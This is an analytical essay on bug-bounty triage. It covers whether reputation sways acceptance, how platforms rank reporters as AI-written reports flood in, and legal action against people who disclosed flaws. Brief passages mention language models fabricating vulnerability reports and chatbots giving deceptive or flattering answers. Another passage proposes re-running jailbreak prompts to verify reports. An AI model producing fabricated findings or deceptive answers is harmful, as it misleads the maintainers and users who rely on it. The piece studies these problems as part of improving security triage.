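If both halves had the same base rate of acceptance, the gap between them would disappear. Zheng and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their published table. In both halves, a rejection by the classifier cut the odds of human acceptance to between an eighth and a ninth of their previous level. As in the earlier example of the veteran and the newcomer who sent in the same text, the difference was in the starting odds, which were nearly 13 to 1 in the high-reputation half and less than 4 to 1 in the other.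 If triagers had been especially forgiving of weak reports from people with high reputations, the classifier's rejection should have reduced the odds less in that half, but it did not.

The calculation could easily miss a modest effect, such as a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction, because it rests on so few reports. The percentages in the paper match 54 rejections by the classifier in the high half and 141 in the low half.

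Zheng and colleagues give two other figures in support of leniency, but neither adds much. Among reports that the classifier accepted, humans rejected 5.31 per cent from the high half and 13.01 per cent from the low half. If humans had rejected the same share of all reports in the low half as in the high half, the low half's figure would fall to about 4.3 per cent, slightly below the high half's. The other figure is the classifier's false positive rate, the share of human-rejected reports that it accepted, which was 69.4 per cent for the high half and 53.4 per cent for the low half. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that weak reports from people with high reputations were more likely to get through, but the rate covers only reports that the human reviewers rejected.

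### Bias inside the base rates

Triagers may still have treated the two halves differently. If they favoured well-known hunters with every kind of report, that bias would have contributed to the gap between the base rates of 92.7 and 79.1 per cent, and giving both halves the same rate would remove it from the comparison. The gap could also arise because well-known hunters write better reports or choose programmes and flaws better. Some of it may come from the scoring itself, since each rejection for spam or irrelevance pushes a hunter towards the low half. The classifier test therefore provides no evidence of bias beyond the raw gap in acceptance rates.

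The same gap could explain the pattern in the pairs. If one report were drawn at random from each half, the chance that humans accepted only the high half's report would be 0.927 × 0.209, or about 0.194, and the chance that they accepted only the low half's would be 0.791 × 0.073, or about 0.058. Among pairs with one acceptance and one rejection, the person with the higher reputation would have the better outcome 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 70 per cent that Zheng and colleagues found.

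This comparison is rough because many of the real pairs may consist of two people from the same half, and reports with similar texts should differ less in quality than reports drawn at random. If the matching had accounted for everything that makes a report valid, base rates could not explain any of the split. But it left out at least the programme's scope and the site's sensitivity, both of which an experienced hunter would consider when deciding where to send a report.

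### What the published text leaves out

The matching also ignored attachments, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Two hunters can describe a flaw in the same words while only one includes a video of the attack working. A triager who accepted only the report with the video would be responding to better proof. Experienced hunters may include such proof more often, and its effect would then look like an effect of reputation.

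Published reports are also not typical of all reports. In a post last edited in December 2015, HackerOne said that an average of 19 per cent of the reports in its programmes were valid. In the sample Zheng and colleagues used, 86 per cent were. Changes over ten years may explain part of the difference, but companies and hunters probably also prefer to publish their successes. If hunters with a reputation to protect are the least willing to publish their rejected reports, the sample will overstate how often companies accept those hunters' reports.

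Private programmes are also mostly missing from the study, because hunters must not talk about them, according to HackerOne's *Invitations*. These programmes favour hunters with high reputations, so the study leaves out much of the work of the people whose advantage it tries to measure. Triagers who deal only with invited hunters may also give reputation more or less weight than those who deal with everyone.

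### The evidence that survives

Despite these problems, among published reports with similar wording and different outcomes, the better outcome more often went to the person with the higher current score. Triagers could see that person's reputation when they decided. This fits bug hunters' complaint that companies don't take people without a reputation seriously. It fits equally well with triagers ignoring the names and accepting reports that had better proof or concerned more sensitive sites.

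Reputation was far from decisive. In 104 of the 259 pairs, the better outcome went to the person whose score was lower than or equal to the other's. Many rejections also seem to follow from the report's content. When GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, judged information-disclosure reports from their text alone, it identified 29 per cent of the invalid ones. It identified 86 per cent when Zheng and colleagues also showed it similar past reports and the reasons why reviewers had rejected some of them. The prompts did not include reputation scores. This suggests that reviewers judged information-disclosure reports fairly consistently, though the result covers only that class of weakness.

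A company sometimes rejects a report and later accepts another about the same flaw on the same system. Such pairs would provide much stronger evidence than the clickjacking reports do. If the rejected reports tended to come from people with low scores at the time, and the accepted ones offered no better proof, differences between companies could not explain the pattern. HackerOne has the attachments, unpublished reports and past scores needed for this comparison.

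## Ranking reporters to cope with floods of AI-written reports

HackerOne's records do not settle whether triagers favour well-known hunters when they judge a report. During 2026, several programmes began to favour such hunters openly. Their rules use a hunter's record to decide how many reports the hunter may send, how soon staff read them or how much a valid one earns. The programmes mostly blame AI for the change. A language model can write a convincing report in minutes, but somebody still has to check whether it is true.

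Checking reports takes a lot of time at curl, an open-source data transfer tool with billions of installations. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. The team was then receiving three or four reports a week. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026 described a stretch with about ten a day. Even if each took one person only three hours, that would be 30 hours of work every day.

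Some of the extra reports describe real vulnerabilities. HackerOne received 76 per cent more submissions in the year to March 2026, but the share that were real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25 per cent, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. At that rate, the number of real vulnerabilities also rose by about 76 per cent. At Bugcrowd, a rival platform, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

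### curl: from false reports to too many true ones

In the first half of 2025, about 20 per cent of the reports to curl were "AI slop" and only about 5 per cent described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). One fabricated report, which he examines in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

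Stenberg first tried to deter the senders. He told the Linux news site LWN that he had asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. This helps explain why platforms came to reward good records as well as punish bad ones, since a user can escape a bad record by opening a new account but needs months to build a good one.

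On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty and left HackerOne. It returned to HackerOne in March, without a bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but better AI tools probably had a larger effect, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

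Even after the reports improved, there were too many, and curl refused to handle any vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced in advance that only customers with paid support contracts would be exempt and get full service. Anyone else who found an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract. The policy explicitly treated reporters differently by status, but because of a commercial obligation, not their credibility. The exemption also seems to have mattered little in practice. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) mentions no new customers and one report sent to his private address, which he ignored.

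Since 26 October, following that month's surge, curl has required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while more serious ones stay private. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity. Each public report starts with an "ASSESS" label, and anyone may debate the verdict, as *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) sets out. Attackers can read the reports too, a risk that Stenberg accepts for lesser flaws. The policy is meant to bring in more people to read reports, without sorting the reporters.

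The new system soon received a test from a sender of very high standing. On 5 November Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, emailed curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities from its OSS-Scanner service, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- three were not bugs;
- one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

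The confirmed share, 11 per cent, was below the year's average, though curl had recently become stricter. Anthropic's name evidently did not make the verdicts more lenient, but it may have helped with access. Although curl tells reporters not to email vulnerabilities, Stenberg himself converted Anthropic's email into individual public reports, with "lots of manual fiddling". A stranger who emailed 45 findings could hardly expect that, though Anthropic, unlike a stranger, had been invited.

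By late November the pressure had eased, with eight new reports in a week and none confirmed, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 21 November 2026. Anthropic then sent 25 more findings. curl postponed all of them until after its 9 December release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026.

### How the platforms sort senders

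GitHub, which hosts code for more than 180 million developers, went further than curl and split its bounty programme in two. Since 27 July 2026, it has paid members of an invitation-only VIP programme at least three times as much as everyone else for a flaw of the same severity (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
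| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

One critical finding qualifies a hunter for VIP status, as do two high, four medium or seven low ones. A newcomer therefore earns $10,000 for a first critical flaw and could earn $30,000 for the next. GitHub openly treats equally good reports differently depending on who sent them, to keep its best hunters. The difference in pay doesn't necessarily affect repairs, but VIPs also get faster responses and a closer relationship with GitHub's engineers, which could affect whether the flaws they report get fixed.

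GitHub's public programme also uses HackerOne's Signal, a hunter's average points per report, to limit submissions. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* and *Restricted from Submissions* describe the procedure:

1. The programme chooses a minimum Signal between −1.0 and 7.0. Most have long used 0.0, and only a minority of active hunters score above 3.0. Only the past 365 days count.
2. A hunter below the minimum gets three trial reports, which cover every programme whose minimum they miss. (GitHub's announcement promised four.)
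3. If a company triages or resolves any of the hunter's reports, the allowance returns to three. A duplicate of a valid report that was still secret returns one.
4. A report that a company closes as Informative, Not Applicable or Spam returns nothing. After the third trial report, the hunter must wait up to 90 days to send another.

If a newcomer's reports succeed one time in twenty, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. If they succeed two times in five, the chance is 78 per cent. The limit therefore lets skilled newcomers through fairly often, but it also penalises an honest report that a company marks "Informative", which takes away no reputation points but uses up a trial.

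Programmes can give reporters who fall below their minimum Signal another way to make contact. Node.js, which set its minimum at 1.0 after receiving over 30 reports in a month, invites them to message its security team on Slack. Private programmes offer no such alternative, because HackerOne selects the hunters and requires an established reputation, a Signal of at least zero and no conduct violations. Each day, HackerOne also checks whether a private programme has received its target number of reports over the past 30 days, and invites more hunters if it hasn't. If hunters already invited use AI to send more reports, the programme will reach its target sooner and newcomers will receive fewer invitations.

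Bugcrowd's triagers used to work through a queue sorted by severity, so a beginner's critical flaw came before a veteran's minor one. Now a "priority queue bypass" moves reports from proven hunters through triage faster. Bugcrowd considers accuracy, number of submissions and consistency over time, but keeps the exact threshold secret. Qualifying hunters also get a badge that triagers and client companies can see. The bypass uses status as evidence of which reports to read first, but because the badge stays visible while triagers judge a report, status could also influence their decision.

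Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* separately restricts new accounts to one report awaiting review at a time, and at most six reports a week, until their accuracy passes 50 per cent. That is a high bar if HackerOne's 25 per cent is any guide, though the two platforms may count differently. The limit also makes slow reviews worse for newcomers, who can send only about three reports a month if each review takes ten days. Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* is more lenient. It starts hunters at two open reports and removes the limit when at least 80 per cent of their last 20 reports are valid.

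### The flaw that Apple's limit kept out

Limiting how many reports a researcher can submit can delay serious ones. In June 2026 Apple capped the number of reports each researcher could have open, and made those who reached the cap wait 30 days or ask for a larger quota. Bynario, a security start-up in Milan with seven staff, reached the cap after ChatGPT helped it identify more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026).

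Apple's cap on bug reports stopped Bynario from filing its report, though some coverage gave the impression that the report had got lost among AI slop. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, the Financial Times's reporting led Apple to contact the company and begin reviewing its findings.

It is less clear which flaw the cap blocked. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* identifies it as CVE-2026-43760, a Screen Sharing flaw that let someone with the right password create files with full system privileges. Apple fixed that flaw on 27 July, about a week before the press coverage, so publicity could have prompted the fix only if journalists had contacted Apple beforehand. *No Country for Old Passwords*, a timeline by the rival security firm Calif, simply lists Bynario as having reported CVE-2026-43760.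 On 6 August Apple fixed another Screen Sharing flaw, which might let an attacker log in without valid credentials, and Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) credits Bynario's founder. The later date fits the newspaper story better, but that alone doesn't show that this was the blocked report.

Apple capped the number of reports rather than ranking reporters by reputation. Bynario was blocked even though it had reported eight vulnerabilities in 2025 and five in 2026. A newspaper's interest, rather than this record, seems to have helped it. Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit, so senders without press attention also had a way to get through, though a slower one if their requests had to wait in a queue. Ticong suggests that Apple fast-track reports based on both their reproducibility and the researcher's history.

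### One day's queue

A simple example shows why platforms like to read reports from proven reporters first, and when they would gain little from it. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a day and staff can read 40. Ten of the 100 come from proven reporters, and 60 per cent of these are valid. The other 90 come from newcomers, and 5 per cent of these are valid.

If staff read the proven reporters' ten reports first, they find six valid ones there and 1.5 among the 30 reports from newcomers they have time for, or 7.5 in all. If they read in random order, they would find 40 per cent of the 10.5 valid reports, or 4.2. Now suppose AI tools improve newcomers' reports until 40 per cent are valid.

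| | Newcomers 5% valid | Newcomers 40% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports that arrive | 10.5 | 42 |
| Found, proven reporters first | 7.5 | 18 |
| Found, random order | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Newcomers' valid reports left unread, proven reporters first | 3 of 4.5 | 24 of 36 |
| Newcomers' valid reports left unread, random order | 2.7 of 4.5 | 21.6 of 36 |

When staff read proven reporters' submissions first, two thirds of newcomers' valid reports go unread. Most of this loss comes from the shortage of staff, because reading in random order would still leave 60 per cent of them unread.

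The gain from ranking has a simple formula when staff have time for all the proven reporters:

extra valid reports found = proven reporters' reports × share of the queue left unread × gap in validity rates

The first set of numbers gives 10 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 3.3 reports, and the second gives 10 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 1.2. If newcomers caught up, ranking would find nothing extra, and proven reporters would just be served sooner. At curl, the general standard has risen sharply. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had almost disappeared since the spring, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. This doesn't show that newcomers have caught up with veterans, since both groups now use AI tools. HackerOne and Bugcrowd could check by publishing monthly validity rates for each group.

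Looking at a single day also doesn't show whether unread reports will be read late or never read. If 60 newcomers' reports go unread every day, 1,800 will be waiting after a month, and a report added to the end of that line will wait 60 days. When a flood recedes, as curl's did between October and late November, staff can work through the backlog, so the ranking only delays newcomers' reports.

### What hunters and maintainers say about triage

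Akgul and colleagues, who built their survey from lists by 56 hunters, found that even before the flood of AI-written reports, hunters' most serious challenges were communication problems, such as unresponsive companies and disputes over decisions. Letting proven hunters bypass the queue should make companies more responsive to them and less responsive to newcomers.

Maintainers, who receive the reports, have different complaints from hunters. Ayala and colleagues used the same method, with 51 maintainers making lists, 90 answering the survey and 17 giving interviews. All had dealt with reports from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Their worst problems were hunters who cared mainly about money or about getting a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the pressure to review reports. Poor communication, a prominent complaint among hunters, troubled maintainers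 least.

Maintainers objected to hunters' motives and to the workload, and a track record is an imperfect guide to either. A hunter can build an excellent record purely for money. Maintainers most valued private disclosure and visibility for their projects, so when curl decided to handle lesser flaws in public, it gave up private disclosure that other maintainers value. Both studies predate the kind of reports that curl now receives.

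### Sorting by proof instead of by sender

A programme can require a working demonstration from everyone. In May 2026, GitHub said it would treat a report as incomplete if it described an impact without showing it. Apple asks for a working exploit or reliable proof of concept, and can pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions. Such rules give an unknown student the same chance as a veteran, but they didn't solve GitHub's problem, since it added the Signal minimum and the VIP programme about two months later. Stenberg says that a demonstration once took reporters a lot of work and now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration is still good evidence if staff can run it, but the effort of making one no longer deters reporters.

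Requiring a deposit would restore a cost to sending reports. Suppose a hunter pays $20 per report, refunded if the report is valid, and a valid report earns $250, GitHub's bounty for a low-severity flaw. A hunter who is right 5 per cent of the time would win $12.50 and lose $19 per report on average, so guessing would lose money. One who is right 60 per cent of the time would win $150 and lose $8. The deposit makes senders use what they know about a report's quality, and it doesn't require a track record. However, it would fall hardest on people with little money and on users who would risk $20 to report a chatbot's deceptive answer with no prospect of a bounty.

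**Reading quotas.** Staff could set aside some of their time for newcomers' reports chosen at random. In the example above, they already read 30 of these a day, but they would have no time for any if proven reporters used AI to send 40 reports a day instead of ten. Reading only those 40 would find 24 valid reports. Giving ten of the 40 places to newcomers would reduce the total to 18.5 if 5 per cent of newcomers' reports were valid, or to 22 if 40 per cent were, but the programme would learn which rate was true. After 20 days, staff would have read 200 newcomers' reports and found about ten valid ones at the lower rate or 80 at the higher. Without a sample like this, a programme could keep ranking people by a difference in report quality that no longer existed.

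On paper, automated reproduction works even better. Suppose software runs each demonstration before a person sees it, and passes 90 per cent of valid reports and 10 per cent of invalid ones. These rates are invented to show the scale of the possible gain. On the original day, about 18 of the 100 reports would pass. Staff could read them all and find 9.45 valid ones without checking who sent them, compared with 7.5 from reading proven reporters first. The 9.45 would include 4.05 of the newcomers' 4.5 valid reports.

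Such software could run a jailbreak prompt a hundred times and count the failures, provided the dangerous answers were unmistakable. It would work less well for flattery or subtle deceit, because someone has to judge each answer. Reports about ordinary software raise the same difficulty. Of Anthropic's 45 findings, 41 identified real problems, and many came with code to reproduce them, but curl's maintainers still had to work out which five were vulnerabilities.

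## Prosecutions and legal threats against people who reported flaws

A triager who doubts an unknown reporter can leave the report at the bottom of the queue, but some recipients have called the police or a lawyer. The reporters in five well-known cases ranged in status from students at a famous university to a freelance contractor, and none had the owner's permission to look for flaws.

| Who, and what they did | Whom they told | Who acted against them, and under which law | How it ended | When the owner fixed the flaw |
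|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out how to forge Boston subway fares (2008) | The transit authority, at a meeting it called five days before their conference talk | The transit authority, mainly under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Ten-day gag order; both sides ended the case in October 2008 | Not by 2023, according to four later testers |
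| Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler collected 114,000 email addresses from AT&T's website (2010) | Journalists, who told AT&T | Federal prosecutors, under the same Act and an identity-fraud law | Auernheimer: 41-month sentence, conviction overturned in 2014. Spitler: three years' probation | Immediately after the journalists' emails |
| Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter, found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a Missouri state website (2021) | The state education department, before publishing | The governor, who threatened prosecution under state law | The prosecutor declined to charge him in February 2022 | Before the newspaper published |
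| Three Maltese students found that the FreeHour app exposed users' data (2022) | The company's founder, with a three-month deadline | The company reported the matter; police charged them under article 337 of the Criminal Code | Presidential pardon in July 2025 | Within 24 hours, according to the company |
| A German contractor found a password that opened a database of about 700,000 shoppers (2021) | The software company, Modern Solution, then a trade blogger | Modern Solution reported him; prosecutors used section 202a of the Criminal Code | Fine of €3,000; his last legal challenge failed in September 2025 | After the blogger became involved |

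Four of the five owners fixed the flaw soon after they or the press heard of it, even though the reporter faced legal action. Any harm to security is more likely to come later, when other people who find flaws decide not to report them.

These cases can't show how often reporters get into legal trouble, or which reporters run the greatest risk, because nobody knows how many people report flaws without permission and are thanked or ignored. Suppose students sent 4,000 reports and professors sent 100, and four students and one professor were prosecuted. The professors' risk per report would be ten times as high, even though more students were prosecuted. The list of known cases is also incomplete, since a lawyer's letter that frightens someone into silence rarely makes the news.

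### One subway system, two groups of students

The MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to explain their attacks on Boston's fare cards at the DEFCON security conference on 10 August 2008. Their announcement began "Want free subway rides for life?" According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), the transit authority (MBTA) heard about the talk and arranged a meeting with them and Ronald Rivest, an MIT professor and network security specialist. The students refused to hand over their slides but agreed to write a three-page summary of the flaws and removed the line about free rides from the announcement. Three days after the meeting, the MBTA sued them and MIT.

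The next day a judge issued a restraining order that stopped the talk. He accepted that describing the attacks to an audience could count as "transmission" of a harmful program under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He also said that "we can't expect people in their early 20s to have sufficient judgment" to avoid a clash between free speech and the prevention of crime. His remark is unusually direct evidence that a judge considered who the reporters were. Their age counted against them, and neither MIT's name nor a professor's involvement made up for it.

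On 19 August a second judge lifted the order. He thought that the Act probably covered sending code to a computer, not talking about security, and that the MBTA had not shown the $5,000 loss the Act required. By then the order had run its full ten days, the conference was over, and the MBTA had put the students' slides in a public court filing.

The students had help that few reporters could get. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented them for free, and eleven computer scientists wrote to the court about how researchers should disclose flaws. The case ended on 7 October, and the students met the MBTA's technical staff two weeks later, according to Computerwoche's *With lawsuit settled, hackers now working with MBTA*. In a joint announcement published by EFF, the two sides promised to improve the fare system together.

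Fifteen years later, four high-school students tried to repeat the MIT work and found that the cards still stored their own balance. Two of them explain in GBH's *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides* (2023) how they learned to write any sum up to about $300 onto a card. Much of the delay was probably due to how hard this type of flaw is to fix. AT&T could change its website in an afternoon, but moving millions of balances from cards to a central database means rebuilding much of a fare system.

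The MBTA did not sue the teenagers, who described its new chief information security officer as extremely nice. They had less standing than MIT students who had a professor with them, so standing can't explain why the agency treated them better. The agency itself had changed, and one of the teenagers thought it had learned from the first lawsuit, which he called a "PR disaster".

### How much they took, and who heard first

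Auernheimer received by far the heaviest sentence of the five cases, and his conduct was the hardest to defend. *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014) sets out the facts. Spitler noticed that AT&T's website filled in an iPad owner's email address when it received the serial number of the owner's SIM card. He changed one digit of the number and got a stranger's address. He then wrote a program that tried one number after another, and Auernheimer helped refine it. While the program was still collecting addresses, Auernheimer emailed journalists to publicise what the two had done. He later gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a few redacted examples.

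Auernheimer said in interviews that his group had notified AT&T, according to Computerworld's *AT&T iPad hacker pleads guilty*, but the appeals court wrote that AT&T learned of the flaw from the journalists. Prosecutors also had chat logs. *New York Man Sentenced To 41 Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, says the logs showed the two men hoping to damage AT&T and promote themselves, and later discussing how to destroy evidence.

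Prosecutors turned the hacking charge into a felony by arguing that the men had acted to further a crime under New Jersey law, which raised the maximum sentence from one year to five. In April 2014 an appeal court overturned Auernheimer's conviction because New Jersey was the wrong place for the trial. The two men had been in California and Arkansas, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The court did not decide whether collecting addresses from a website that required no password was a crime. Auernheimer left prison the day of the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'*.

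In their press release, prosecutors put "security research" in quotation marks when describing the men's group, Goatse Security. A university laboratory could probably have persuaded a jury more easily that it was doing research. But a professor who copied 114,000 addresses, told the press first and talked about destroying evidence would also have been in serious trouble, so the case is weak evidence of how much status alone matters.

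Spitler belonged to the same group as Auernheimer, found the flaw and wrote the program, yet he got three years' probation. The Star's *US man gets probation in iPad hack attack* (2014) reports that he avoided a possible 18 months in prison because of what the judge called his evident remorse. He had pleaded guilty, while Auernheimer went to trial and had handled the publicity. These differences seem more likely than standing to explain why their sentences differed.

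Renaud, the Missouri reporter, did almost the opposite of Auernheimer. He worked for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* and found teachers' Social Security numbers in the HTML of a public page, the code that any visitor's browser receives. More than 100,000 numbers were at risk, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Missouri prosecutor won't charge reporter Parson called 'criminal,' 'hacker'* (2022), he alerted the education department to three of them. Missourinet's *Missouri prosecutor declines to charge reporter for finding state website flaw* (2022) reports that the newspaper said it had told the department and given it time to remove the data before publishing. Governor Mike Parson still threatened prosecution.

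State officials had first planned to thank him. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Emails show Missouri officials ready to thank St. Louis Post-Dispatch reporter* describes emails in which the department and the governor's office proposed statements for a press release. Renaud's job, his conduct and the flaw did not change between the plan to thank him and the governor's threat, so none of these alone can explain the reversal. Embarrassment might explain it. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that the site had exposed the data since 2011, two years after the Office of Administration, which Parson now oversaw, became responsible for securing the state's computer systems.

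Renaud's job at a newspaper may have both provoked the threat and limited the damage. A reporter can embarrass a governor statewide, but Renaud also had an employer that, in his words, "never wavered". In an interview quoted in St. Louis Public Radio's *Prosecutor* (2022), the county prosecutor said he had found no criminal intent, although Renaud's act "may have technically been a crime". A law that broad leaves much to the prosecutor's discretion, which a reporter's standing could influence, though nothing public shows that it did here. The prosecutor also cited cost as a reason for not bringing charges.

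### When proof of a flaw becomes evidence of a crime

The German contractor also told the owner first, but the courts convicted him. A customer of Modern Solution had asked him, a self-employed programmer, to investigate a problem with the company's software, which connected small online shops to large ones such as Otto and Kaufland. In one of the software's files he found an unencrypted database password that was the same for every customer. The database contained the names, addresses and account details of about 700,000 shoppers. Scherschel writes in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the company was uncooperative when he reported this, so he went to a blogger who covered online retail. Modern Solution then closed the hole and reported both men to the police, who searched the contractor's home and took his work equipment.

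Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to obtain data that is not intended for you and has special protection against unauthorised access. The courts disagreed about whether a password that anyone could read in the software was special protection:

1. The local court in Jülich refused to hear the case in 2023, because nobody had effectively protected the data.
2. The regional court in Aachen overruled it, holding that a password was enough.
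3. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the contractor and fined him €3,000.
4. Aachen dismissed his appeal in November 2024, and a higher court in Cologne found no legal error in July 2025.
5. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint on 15 September 2025 and gave no reasons.

The Aachen court said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he saw other people's data. Instead, he took screenshots, which counted heavily against him. Many disclosure policies have a similar rule, but triagers also want proof. This conflict is likely to affect unknown reporters more than well-known ones, whose word a company may accept without a screenshot of the customer records. If so, low status can lead people to gather evidence that is later used to convict them.

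The defence repeatedly stressed that he was working for a customer who had received the password with the software, but this made no apparent difference to the verdict. Modern Solution even used his profession against him. In its complaint to the police, the company claimed that he wanted to harm it because he was developing a rival product, according to Scherschel's *Modern Solution*. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger, who had publicised the flaw. This suggests that entering the database mattered, rather than publishing the flaw, though a blogger may also benefit from a journalist's standing.

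Proving a flaw also caused trouble for the Maltese students. FreeHour, the country's largest student app, had a flaw that gave every user the powers of an administrator. One of the three, Giorgio Grigolo, demonstrated this by making a small change in the app, taking a screenshot and changing it back. The Malta Independent's *Students, lecturer accused of ethical hacking granted presidential pardon* (2025) reports that this led to a charge against him in addition to the unauthorised access charge that all three faced.

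They were also the only reporters in the five cases who asked the owner for money. BusinessNow.mt's *What the hack* quotes their email to FreeHour's founder, Zach Ciappara. They gave the company three months to fix the flaw before they published, "as is customary", and added that they "would also be eligible for a bug bounty". Bounty hunters would recognise both customs, but the head of a small company with no bounty programme might read them as a threat and a demand for payment. The police did not charge the students with extortion, however, and Ciappara says he reported them because European data protection law required it. He says FreeHour never wanted the students in trouble. A security specialist told BusinessNow.mt that he doubted there was any such duty.

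Police arrested the three in November 2022, strip-searched them and seized their equipment. Charges followed in March 2025. Mark Joseph Vella, a University of Malta lecturer who had proofread an email to FreeHour, was charged as an accomplice. His university position evidently didn't protect him. In *There is NO WAY we ended up getting arrested for this*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, the students mixy1, Scerri and girogio said the university had distanced itself from them and stopped one of them from tutoring.

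Publicity seems to have helped the students more than any affiliation. They went to the press five months after their arrest, and they credit persistent media pressure for the pardon. According to MaltaToday's *Cabinet recommends pardon for students and lecturer charged with hacking*, the Cabinet said it recommended the pardon because Malta had no legal framework for ethical hacking at the time. In their talk, the students said that the pardon had technically still not ended their court case, and that the justice minister had warned them they would face arrest again if they repeated what they had done.

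### Hired professionals in an Iowa jail

Dallas County arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn for assessing courthouse security, despite their professional credentials. Both worked for Coalfire, a security company, and the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired them to try to break into its computers and buildings. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they say the authorisation covered five locations. It was in writing, and the rules allowed them to pick locks, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

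On 11 September 2019, DeMercurio and Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse. Six law enforcement officials checked their story and told them they were free to go, according to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The county arrested them anyway, and they spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges, with bail at $100,000. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass the following month. McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, protested because he wanted the charges dropped altogether, and prosecutors later dropped them.

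This case is a harder test of credentials than the other five, since the men had both professional standing and permission, which officials confirmed on the spot. Still, picking the locks of a courthouse looks more like a crime than reading a web page does. The men had also been hired by a state body but were arrested by a county, and a contract is little help if the people making the arrest don't accept that whoever signed it had the right to give permission.

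DeMercurio and Wynn's standing may have helped them more afterwards. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000. None of the people in the other five cases is known to have received compensation. But DeMercurio and Wynn could sue for wrongful arrest because they had written permission, which depended more on conduct and paperwork than on reputation.

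Status more clearly helps reporters pay for lawyers. Coalfire and the *Post-Dispatch* backed their employees, and the MIT students had free lawyers within days. The Maltese students received a grant from the Security Research Legal Defense Fund. BusinessNow.mt's *American security research fund awards 20000 grant to Maltese student hackers* lists financial need among the fund's criteria. The German contractor had to pay the costs of the proceedings on top of his fine. A reporter backed by an employer or a famous university can withstand a weak case that would ruin someone working alone, even if the law treats them identically.

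### Fear among people who have not been sued

The best-known figure on deterrence comes from a survey that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published in 2016. Of 414 security researchers, 60 per cent named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The figure doesn't show how many flaws they actually kept to themselves, or whether they published any without telling the vendor, as Auernheimer did.

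In a newer survey by Akgul and colleagues, bug hunters ranked legal threats near the bottom of their challenges, which suggests less fear, at least among people who work within bounty programmes. This is compatible with the earlier result, because bounty programmes give hunters permission to test, whereas the earlier question covered vendors in general, many of which had no programme. Hunters may also consider legal threats a small problem because they avoid companies that might sue. Neither survey compares unknown and established researchers who have found the same flaw at the same kind of company, which is the evidence most needed here.

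The Boston case affected people in opposite ways. In December 2022 the *Boston Globe* covered the work of Bobby Rauch, who had also cloned the MBTA's cards. One of the teenagers told GBH that Rauch was much more afraid of the agency because it had sued researchers before, and that he had hired a lawyer. The same lawsuit reassured the teenagers because the students had won. Rauch went ahead too, but he had to pay for advice first, which someone with less money might not have done. Scherschel notes that after the Modern Solution verdict, some German researchers said they would stop reporting flaws in such situations. Those are statements of intent, and nobody has published a count of reports before and after the case.

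### Testing AI models

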